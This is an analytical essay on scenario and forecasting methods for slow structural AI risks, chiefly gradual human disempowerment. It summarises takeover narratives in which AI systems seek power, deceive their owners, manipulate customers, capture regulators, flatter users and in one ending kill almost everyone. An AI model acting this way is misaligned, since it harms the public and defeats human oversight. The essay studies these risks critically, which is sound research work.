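# Scenario and foresight methods for slow-moving structural AI risks

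## Why risks without an event are hard to study

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) arise from how the technology changes incentives and institutions, rather than from one person's misuse or one machine's malfunction. Some would cause harm slowly. People could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture across several decades, through small changes that each looked reasonable to whoever made them, without any single event marking the loss. Researchers cannot collect past cases of such a loss or stage one in a laboratory, so they have borrowed methods from military planning, business strategy, engineering and climate policy. These include written scenarios, diagrams of cause and effect, expert surveys, forecasting questions, and techniques for choosing a policy when nobody agrees on the odds. Some of these methods may help their users reason more carefully, while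 others may produce little more than a plausible story.

### Misuse, accident and structure

In the 2010s, most writing on AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that someone used AI to do harm, for instance to forge a video or automate a fraud. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when the causes often lie much further back. They gave the example of European railways before the First World War, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. On one well-known reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to start and widen a war that many of them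 entered for defensive reasons.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) test for a structural risk by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. Taking away a criminal's access to a tool reduces the risk of misuse, and making an engineer more careful reduces the risk of an accident, but a structural risk would stay about the same. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

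The categories overlap. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) more recently divide risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals people did not want) and systemic risks, which no single actor intends, but they concede that most real cases mix these causes.

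A structural cause can still lead to a very visible event. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example, if AI made hidden nuclear missiles easier to find, states might feel pressed to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war would have a clear date. Non-event risks are harder to study because the harm builds up without any datable incident to show that it has happened.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

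Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave the fullest statement of such a risk in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. These systems have also always depended on human labour and thought, so a system that badly failed its people tended to damage itself. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence that follows if AI replaces human participation and ends this dependence.

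Consumer spending accounts for around 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour makes up around 60%. People earn by working, and firms make what earners want to buy. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and their wishes have less influence on what firms produce. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that does not. In culture, ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so beliefs that ruined their believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and spread material would weaken that limit. The state needs citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom can refuse an order, and AI offers a substitute for them in all three roles.

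Nothing here requires a rebellious machine. Each AI system can do what its owner asked while the whole drifts away from what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems such as the economy and politics can be harmful as well as corrective. People who notice that the economy no longer serves them can vote for redistribution, but companies that grow rich on AI can also use the money to shape law and opinion. Causal loop diagrams are designed to show feedback loops like these. Kulveit and colleagues add that state payments would not solve the problem, because the people living on them would then depend on the state's goodwill.

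They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The relative form is harder to detect because growth would be high, public services efficient, and crime perhaps lower than before.

The case rests on mechanisms and historical analogies. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial and possibly irreversible, but give no probability of their own. Others dispute the thesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios as a class and identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. Another dispute, which seems at least as important, is over how much of institutions' decent behaviour comes from their need for people and how much from votes, laws and habits that might outlast that need. If votes, laws and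 habits account for a large share, the conclusion would not follow even if AI replaced most human labour.

### Where ordinary risk analysis runs out

Engineers have a well-developed method for studying dangers, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to apply it to AI. The analyst first writes down a chain that leads from a single initiating event to a concrete harm, including the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, and the points at which a safeguard may work or fail. The analyst then estimates how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be.

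One standard form of risk analysis is the event tree. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model capable of highly convincing phishing messages without enough safeguards. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that outcome. To take invented numbers, suppose a dangerous release happens once in ten years, and two safeguards each fail independently one time in a hundred. The harm then occurs about once in 100,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year). This estimate may be poor, but readers can see which inputs to dispute.

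An event tree starts with an initiating event, and gradual disempowerment doesn't have one. A state's reliance on AI grows a little every year, so any year the analyst picks as the start is arbitrary. Safeguards are also hard to represent. An election can have an honest count and an orderly handover and still matter less than the one before it, and a branch marked "works" or "fails" can't record that decline.

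The final outcome is also hard to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but grants that any assessment involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. People could also keep formal authority after losing real influence. Two competent analysts could therefore agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about whether the harm had already occurred. Kulveit and colleagues say that identifying the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised is an open research question, and they acknowledge that many of the systems in question have no outside reference point to measure against.

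The frequency of structural risks is also hard to estimate. Touzet and colleagues find historical data lacking even for ordinary AI hazards, and recommend structured expert judgement and computer simulation to fill the gap. That gap should at least narrow, since the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, holds over 1,000 cases, according to Grey and Segerie. But no society has yet lost its influence to machines, and an incident database would have no obvious way to record such a loss. Because the horizon is decades long, analysts may also never find out that their estimates were wrong.

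Some engineering methods suit structural AI risks better than event trees do. System-theoretic process analysis treats an organisation as nested control loops and looks for unsafe control, even where no component has broken. But the analyst must still specify who is supposed to control what and which outcomes count as losses, and for these risks people disagree about both.

The UK government has run into the same difficulty. It scores acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, by their likelihood over the next five years (two for malicious acts), in bands from below 0.2% to above 25% (*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). It classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and assesses chronic risks separately. *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025) explains that these risks are systemic and enduring, which makes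 the usual probabilistic assessment less effective. Its 26 assessments draw on workshops and existing scenarios instead.

The drawback of that choice, as Touzet and colleagues reasonably argue, is that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. A minister with a limited budget learns very little about how much to spend on a risk from hearing that it is serious, slow and impossible to quantify.

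### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

Engineers and planners use the word "scenario" differently. Touzet and colleagues use it to mean a causal chain whose probabilities have yet to be assigned. In planning, and from here on, a scenario is a structured description of one possible future and the path to it, with or without a stated probability. A forecast is a statement about the future that includes a probability and that someone can later score. "Company taxes will supply more than a fifth of the average rich country's tax revenue in 2035" becomes a forecast once its author adds "with a probability of 15%". Foresight is organised work on several possible futures to inform current decisions.

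The usual argument for scenarios over forecasts appeals to deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, defines this as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. Gradual disempowerment fits all three parts of this definition. Political scientists disagree about why states respond to citizens, nobody has a defensible probability for the path as a whole, and some people would happily live in a rich, well-run country that ignored them. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that methods built on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in such conditions. But the label can also serve as an excuse not to forecast the parts of a problem that can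 be forecast, such as tax revenue.

Scenario work began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, studied how a nuclear war between two armed powers might start and unfold. Such a war would be an event, unlike a slow-moving structural risk, but there were no past cases to count. Kahn instead wrote out imagined sequences of decisions and called them "scenarios," a word he took from the film business. *The Year 2000* (1967), by Kahn and Anthony Wiener, described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that focus attention on causes and decision points.

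Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, adapted the scenario method for business around 1970. His team presented managers with accounts of how oil-exporting countries might restrict supply and raise prices, and the oil shock of October 1973 made the team famous. Writing in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, Wack put little weight on having guessed right and argued that the work succeeded only if it changed how managers saw the world. Governments still use scenarios with that aim. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers a set of AI futures to plan with.

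### The tax-base example

One part of the disempowerment argument is concrete enough to apply every method to. Kulveit and colleagues write that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' labour, would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented.

Governments today rely largely on taxes on work. In 2023, social security contributions supplied an average of 25.5% of tax revenue in the OECD's 38 mostly rich member countries, and personal income tax supplied 23.7% (OECD, *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024*, 2025). Together they made up about half of tax revenue, compared with 11.9% from taxes on company profits. Personal income tax also falls on rents and dividends, but employees' pay was its main source in all 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) had a breakdown.

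Suppose AI takes over most office work during the 2030s. Wages fall, and income tax revenue falls with them. Parliament raises taxes on AI companies, with wide public support, and uses the money to pay every citizen an income. Spending on universities slips, because a skilled workforce no longer brings in much revenue. In the 2040s voters elect a party that has promised to restrict AI. Finance officials point out that the restriction would cut the funds for pensions and for the citizens' income, and the new government drops its promise. The same thing happens after the next election. By 2050 the state gets most of its revenue from AI profits, and although elections continue on schedule, citizens can no longer make the state change course.

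The example's date and end-state are assumptions made for study, and nobody has shown that they are likely. It is hard to identify which step did the harm, since most voters would have supported the new taxes and the alternative was a bankrupt state. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to adopt a tax on AI use early, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The proposal may be sensible, but it would also move public revenue in the direction the example describes.

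The link between a state's revenue and its responsiveness is the contested part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues rely on rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can afford to ignore their people. *Position* makes the same comparison but says that most people in such states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty, which is wrong for those two countries. The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens and give them little say, which is closer to the future in question. Norway is evidence against the link. According to the OECD, company taxes, swollen by oil and gas, brought in 28.8% of its tax revenue in 2023, more than personal income tax did, and Norwegian voters still change their governments. However, Norway had competitive elections long before it found oil, and it still raises about 45% of its revenue from personal income tax and social contributions.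 It shows that an established democracy can absorb a good deal of such income, but not whether one could absorb a majority share from an industry that had also replaced its citizens' work.

Existing data will not settle the question either. Personal income tax has fallen from around 30% of OECD revenue in the 1980s to 23.7%, but this is weak evidence of early drift because about two points of the fall come from new member countries and most of the period predates modern AI. Employees' pay shrank as a share of the personal income tax base in most countries between 2011 and 2023, yet labour taxes drove total revenue to a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* mentions that automation could erode the tax base, but treats this purely as a loss of government income. Statisticians can measure revenue, but what matters is citizens' power to make the state change course, and no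 statistical office publishes a series on that.

A dozen people could use these materials to write a dozen convincing accounts of 2050. To assess what a method adds, we can ask whether it rules out any of those accounts, whether the people who use it judge the risk better afterwards or only with more confidence, and whether its result could turn out to be wrong in a way that someone would notice.

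## How written scenarios of slow disempowerment are made and read

A convincing account of 2050 is easy to write, so a scenario's value depends partly on how its writers chose that account over others. They usually use one of two methods. Some write a single timeline from the present to an ending. Others draw a two-axis grid. They pick two drivers (uncertain factors that help determine how the future turns out) and write a story for each of the four combinations.

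### Writing a single timeline

The best-documented timeline is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research and soon far surpass people. In one of its two endings, the systems kill almost everyone in 2030. The story is abrupt, but *AI 2027* explains its method much more fully than the main slow scenarios explain theirs.

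They wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the next period, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started over several times. More than 100 people commented, and about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, informed the plot. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a session lasts four hours and involves 8 to 14 players. It starts in April 2027 of the story, just after the company has built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen it. The organisers chose this point because they consider it the last moment in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

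Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the compromises of scenario writing in an episode of the podcast AXRP, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but a vague story gives critics nothing to disagree with. Choosing the most likely event at every step also produces a future that is too calm. Suppose some great shock has a 3% chance of happening each month. A story built month by month in this way would contain no shock, although the chance of at least one within three years is about 67%. This error matters more in slow scenarios because they cover more time. Such a shock would be almost certain over the 24 years to 2050, yet a story of smooth decline leaves it out.

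Timelines are also hard to revise. Lifland told AXRP that the lead author's estimate for superhuman AI had moved later by the time of publication. The team made few changes, he said, because shifting the plot by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting.

The authors wrote the catastrophic ending first. They then wrote a hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, partly to show which decisions separated the two and partly to avoid seeming more certain than they were. They also tried to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than a few months, but gave up because they could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. Abandoning a draft like this is one of the few ways writing a timeline can rule something out, although here the only test was the authors' own sense of what was realistic.

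### Crossing two drivers

To build a grid, writers choose a question, list the drivers that affect it, and keep the two that seem both most important and most uncertain. They give each driver two possible states and write a story for each of the four cells. In the tax-base example, one driver could be how much paid work AI replaces, and the other could be who owns the AI companies.

| | A few investors own the AI companies | Most citizens own a share |
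|---|---|---|
| **AI replaces some paid work** | Taxes on wages still fund the state, while rich companies lobby it | Taxes on wages still fund the state, and citizens receive small dividends |
| **AI replaces most paid work** | The tax-base example: the state lives on AI profits, and citizens live on the state | Citizens live on dividends, which the state taxes but does not hand out |

The bottom right cell is useful because an author writing forward from today might never reach it, and because it suggests that the danger depends on ownership as well as automation. But the grid describes four outcomes without explaining how any of them would come about, which is what people disagree about when a risk is slow. The drivers may also be linked. If replacing workers concentrates ownership, the bottom right cell may be close to impossible, and the table would not show this.

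Two drivers also leave out a great deal, including the difference between an established democracy and a monarchy. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, chose nine drivers for its AI scenarios. Because a two-axis framework cannot include that many, CFG used morphological analysis, which can combine many drivers.

### Three slow narratives

The first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow failure that begins with the gap between what people can measure and what they want. A police force can reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime, and a company can raise its profits without serving its customers well. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for whatever improves the measured figure. In the scenario, companies end up manipulating customers and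 capturing regulators. When investors try to use their profits to change the world, their advisers merely persuade them that they have succeeded.

For a while people notice these failures and correct the measures. But as the system grows more complex, the corrections also require AI, which again pursues something measurable. Christiano expects voters to sense that something is wrong but direct their anger poorly, and states that slow the technology down to fall behind. He also expects educated people to disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, because many people really will be getting richer.

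The second half of the post describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and it ends in sudden breakdown. In the comments, Christiano conceded that the slower first half was misleading in one respect, because the whole period might seem brief to an onlooker. He gave 2048 to 2049 as an example.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different kind of slow scenario, in which smaller harms accumulate and weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has spread to democracies, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. A cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots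 spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Governments could have prevented much of this, but politics and corporate resistance to taxation kept them from funding an adequate basic income. Distrust and domestic crises then leave them unable to respond to the attack together.

The harm in Kasirzadeh's story builds up slowly but ends in an event that everyone would notice, so it is only partly a non-event risk. AI companies also go untaxed in that story, while in the tax-base example parliament taxes them. Both stories end badly, so a reader who accepts both could treat either outcome as a warning sign. To avoid that, each story has to include the observations that would count against it.

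The most recent of the three narratives is Sahoo (2026), *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Its full title places it around 2049, though the text contains few dated steps. By then, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, has arrived. Policy myopia is the tendency of governments to neglect slow problems while dealing with visible crises. AI systems that compete for attention make it worse by amplifying whatever is most alarming. Officials then come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and hand more decisions to machines. Experts in prevention leave or move to emergency work, and the government loses the ability to question what the machines recommend. The values built into those systems stay fixed while people's values change.

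Citizens and officials still have the votes and formal powers to stop this. Sahoo argues that the usual safeguards, such as registers for challenging automated decisions, depend on the expertise that has disappeared. They may even make matters worse by making the decisions look accountable. Sahoo proposes deliberate inefficiency, including protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate over major decisions.

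Sahoo supports the narrative with a simple model:

next year's human capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

Here capacity means the ability of institutions to challenge and change what AI recommends. D is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, from 0 to 1, and U is 1 if the institutions' capacity goes unused and 0 if it is used. With full delegation and no use, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in under four years. Sahoo reports that institutions pass a point of no return after about 18 years, or 25 with the standard safeguards, and that every set of parameters tried produces such a point.

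That finding is much weaker than it sounds because the multiplier can never exceed 1, so capacity in the model can fall or stay the same but can't grow. The equation therefore assumes the irreversibility that the paper presents as a result. It also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports under the full set of reforms. In the historical evidence, Sahoo puts American federal spending on prevention at $150 billion in 2007 and describes this as about 86% of all federal spending, when it was closer to 5%. Sahoo also criticises other proposals for treating the amplification of alarming news as an outside input, but acknowledges in the appendix that this model does the same. The causal story may still be right, but the mathematics does not make it more likely.

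### Taking a passage apart

Narrative analysis is a way of reading written scenarios critically. The analyst splits a text into separate claims and labels each with who acts, whether it marks a turning point, and which unstated assumptions it depends on. These labels are called codes. Ideally, two people code the same text separately, using the same written instructions, and then compare results. Where they disagree, either the instructions or the text is probably vague.

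Christiano's short passage on resistance is a good one to try coding. It includes the sentence "Some states may really put on the brakes, but they will rapidly fall behind." The table gives codes for that sentence and the ones just before it.

| Claim | Who acts | Turning point | Unstated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people sense that something has gone wrong | The public | None | They cannot identify the cause |
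| Strong movements for reform may arise, but won't be well directed | Unnamed reformers | None | No party, court or expert turns the anger into workable law |
| Some states may slow AI down | Unnamed states | Yes, undated | Rival states do not join them |
| Those states will fall behind economically and militarily | Nobody | None | Falling behind costs them control of their own future |

The coding shows that the passage uses "may" for resistance and "will" for its failure. It doesn't describe anyone defeating the reformers or taking control from the cautious states. A country can be poorer and weaker than its neighbours and still govern itself, so the argument is missing a step, presumably conquest or coercion, which readers must supply.

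Readers do fill in such steps differently. A Vox journalist took Christiano's post to describe a future without armies of robots seizing control. The AI researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that the post's wording systematically encouraged that mistake, and Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state.

The tax-base example depends on the claim that a newly elected government drops its promise to restrict AI once officials explain the cost. This assumes that no other tax could replace the lost revenue, and that voters who chose restriction twice would not accept a smaller income in return. Nobody could examine the story as a whole in the same way, but an economist could examine the first assumption and a pollster the second.

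Narrative analysis can't show that an assumption is false. A coder hostile to a scenario will find more gaps in it than a sympathetic one, and a skilled writer can fill every gap without making the scenario any more likely.

### Slow and abrupt stories compared

Abrupt narratives give a coder much more to record than gradual ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues narrate 2027 month by month. In their hopeful ending, a named committee votes 6–4 to slow down. In the other ending, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people could have kept control. Some of these details will turn out to be wrong, and readers will be able to tell which.

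Slow narratives have fewer such steps, and much of their explanation rests on the claim that incentives push towards some outcome. Such claims can be sound, but they explain little until the author says how strong the incentive is, whom it affects and what works against it. Slow scenarios tend to omit the opposing forces, and *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises them for showing no meaningful opposition.

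Part of the vagueness comes from the subject. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority and no agreed objectives, so there may be no single decision that an author could put a date on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so a slow narrative has to explain both. Christiano suggested a reason for the second condition in an interview with AXRP (2021). He argued that once machines do almost everything, almost everyone doing anything in the world will oppose a return to human control.

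The two kinds of story differ less in duration than their names suggest. Christiano's slow decline might take a year or two. In the catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*, about two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the killing. During that time, leaders keep up the appearance of leading, many people live on a generous basic income, and people trust the AI more with each week that passes without a betrayal.

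### Why would capable people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay posted online, raises the most serious objection to the slow story: why would the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies let themselves lose control? If AI systems do what their owners want, these leaders can have truthful, superhuman AI advisers to warn them in time. They should also be able to reach an agreement, because there are so few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly, and a gradual process gives them time to respond. The essay therefore concludes that power is likely to become concentrated in a small elite. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Shulman made a related argument against Christiano, that people with fairly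 trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and reverse most of the damage.

One reply is that leaders who see the danger may still be unable to act on it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post written in support of the thesis, argues that companies and governments that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't. On this view, stopping the use of AI everywhere would take even more coordination than stopping its development, and governments have managed neither.

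*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also replies to its own objection with a scenario that has around 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms selling products built on the companies' models. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers. Truthful assistants exist, but most people deny that they are any more truthful. The minority who listen to the truthful assistants use AI more cautiously, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. The reply is coherent, but it requires AI that stays slightly untrustworthy for years. It also replaces a small group of leaders with a large, competitive market, so the original objection still holds where a handful of people are in charge.

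The objection is much weaker against the tax-base example. A truthful adviser could correctly tell the finance minister every year that taxing AI profits was the best available way to pay for pensions. The minister would lose nothing by agreeing, but citizens would lose influence, a possibility already granted in the objection.

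## Plausible stories and their probability

The tax-base example is easier to believe when it includes the finance officials explaining the budget to a newly elected government, because that scene shows how citizens could lose their hold over the state by 2050, which a bare claim would not. But any added detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true, so a scenario can become more convincing and less probable at the same time.

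### Why detail persuades

The conjunction rule is that the probability of A and B both happening is at most the probability of A: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). It holds because every future that contains both A and B also contains A.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break this rule. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read a sketch of Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, so the researchers changed the wording for another group to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In that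 group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely.

Other experiments in the same paper come closer to scenario writing. In July 1982, the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The forecasters therefore rated the combination more than three times as likely as the suspension alone, although it had to be less likely. They also gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, but 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic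 rise in oil prices.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The Poland version seems unlikely to have shown its readers a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had not considered, because the forecasters were professionals and, in 1982, Poland had been under martial law for months. Even if it did, someone reading a scenario is in the same position as those forecasters, with one detailed story and no shorter version to compare it with. For this reason, Tversky and Kahneman suggest that separate groups may give a more realistic picture of everyday judgement.

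The causal link between the events strongly affects how often people make this error. In another experiment, students judged whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The longer description was chosen by 58%. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the error. Scenario writers put much of their effort into causal links of this kind. Tversky and Kahneman also found that a motive adds most to a story's apparent likelihood when it is plausible but does not come to mind unprompted, and the finance officials fit that description well.

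They also found that asking for counts instead of percentages reduced the error. When the health survey question asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. The error rate fell to 25% when the question asked how many men out of 100, and to 11% when students also estimated the number of men over 55 first. Scenario readers can similarly estimate how many countries a scenario would occur in, rather than its probability as a percentage.

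### Eight steps in a hundred countries

Suppose 100 rich democracies are at the start of the tax-base example, and at each step 80% of those still following the story continue to the next. The 80% figure is invented and probably too high.

| Step | Countries still following the story |
|---|---|
| AI takes over most office work | 80 |
| Wages fall, and income tax revenue falls with them | 64 |
| Parliament replaces the revenue with taxes on AI companies | 51 |
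| The state uses the money to pay every citizen an income | 41 |
| Spending on universities slips | 33 |
| Voters elect a party that promised to restrict AI | 26 |
| The new government drops its promise | 21 |
| The same thing happens after the next election | 17 |

A story with eight steps, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.17 (0.8⁸), so it fails about five times in six even though every step is likely. The result is very sensitive to the probability of each step, rising to 0.43 at 0.9 per step and falling to 0.06 at 0.7. Few people could say with confidence whether 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 is the right number for how parliaments will behave in the 2030s.

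The multiplication is valid only if each number is conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of a step assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

People who multiply the probabilities of a scenario's stages often forget that each probability should assume the earlier stages have already happened. Before the 2016 American primaries, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. According to Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass each stage after passing the ones before. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than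 he seemed at the start, so his chance at the sixth could be much higher than 50%.

*Multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the same dispute, describes the supposed fallacy as listing stages, giving each a probability and multiplying the probabilities to get a small number. Critics of this method object that anyone who looks hard enough can do this to almost any claim. The post concedes that a low estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable in advance. The likelier mistake was to imply that, after passing four stages, Trump would still have no more than a 50% chance at each of the remaining two.

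Several steps of the tax-base example depend on earlier ones. If AI takes over most office work, wages will very probably fall. A parliament that has lost its income tax revenue has few other ways to raise money. Once one government has dropped its promise for budgetary reasons, the next one will probably do the same. Raising the probability of each of these three steps from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the probability of the whole scenario from 17% to 28%.

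Other steps are part of the story but aren't needed for the outcome. The state could end up funded by AI profits, with citizens unable to change its course, even if universities did well and no second election tested whether citizens could change it. Removing those two steps brings the total to 37%. A reader can therefore reach 17% or 37% from much the same beliefs, depending on how carefully they separate the events of the story from the conditions for the outcome.

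Multiplication is still valid here. The formula above is a theorem, and the errors come from the numbers people put into it. Van Gelder suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people so often fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. In ordinary life, passing one stage usually is evidence about the next, so people may be carrying a sensible habit over to cases where the stages are independent.

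The best-known attempt to multiply through an AI risk is Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* (2021). Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against human wishes would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. The calculation had six conditions, each assuming the earlier ones:

- People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically (65%).
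- They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive (40%).
- Some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has lost power altogether (40%).
- The loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the six inputs is about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. One reader of the draft objected that 5% meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen, which seemed far too confident. This objection is weak, because any low estimate implies confidence in the opposite. Still, if each input were 11% too low, the product would be about half of what it should be. Someone who is slightly reluctant to go above 80% or 90% at any step will always get a small answer.

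### Ten unlikely routes

Carlsmith suggested adding perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit the six conditions. Whether that is enough depends on how many other routes exist. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Gradual disempowerment could be similar. Citizens might lose influence through taxation, through the replacement of soldiers and officials, or through AI systems that shape public opinion, even if no single route were likely.

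Suppose there are ten independent routes to an outcome, each with a 5% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Proving the tax-base example impossible would lower that total only to about 37%. It is easy to show that a detailed story is unlikely, but this is only weak evidence that the outcome is unlikely.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which catastrophe requires all six conditions to hold, with that of the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022, posting as So8res) puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% and argues that avoiding it means following a narrow, treacherous path. The two also disagree about AI itself, so the structure of their arguments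 cannot explain the whole gap between 5% and 90%. But structure does affect how doubt changes the estimate, since doubt about any step lowers the risk in Carlsmith's argument, while doubt about any safeguard raises it in Soares's.

Adding up routes can overstate the risk if we assume they are independent. Suppose all ten depend on a single event that has a 10% chance, such as AI replacing nearly all paid work, and that each route has a 50% chance if that event happens. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens is about 10% instead of 40%. Many routes to disempowerment share a condition of this kind. An author can also inflate the total by splitting one route into two and giving each half 5%, even though the actual risk is the same.

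### When experts imagine too many futures

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts make roughly this mistake when they work with scenarios. His long study of political forecasting, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), is best known for finding that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, predict better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. A later chapter tests scenario consultants' claim that imagining several detailed futures cures overconfidence.

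Tetlock had experts work through possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. The experts then imagined specific ways Canada might break up, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta moving closer to the United States. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158% on average. Foxes who specialised in the subject made this error most, while hedgehogs tended to dismiss the odder possibilities and so avoided it.

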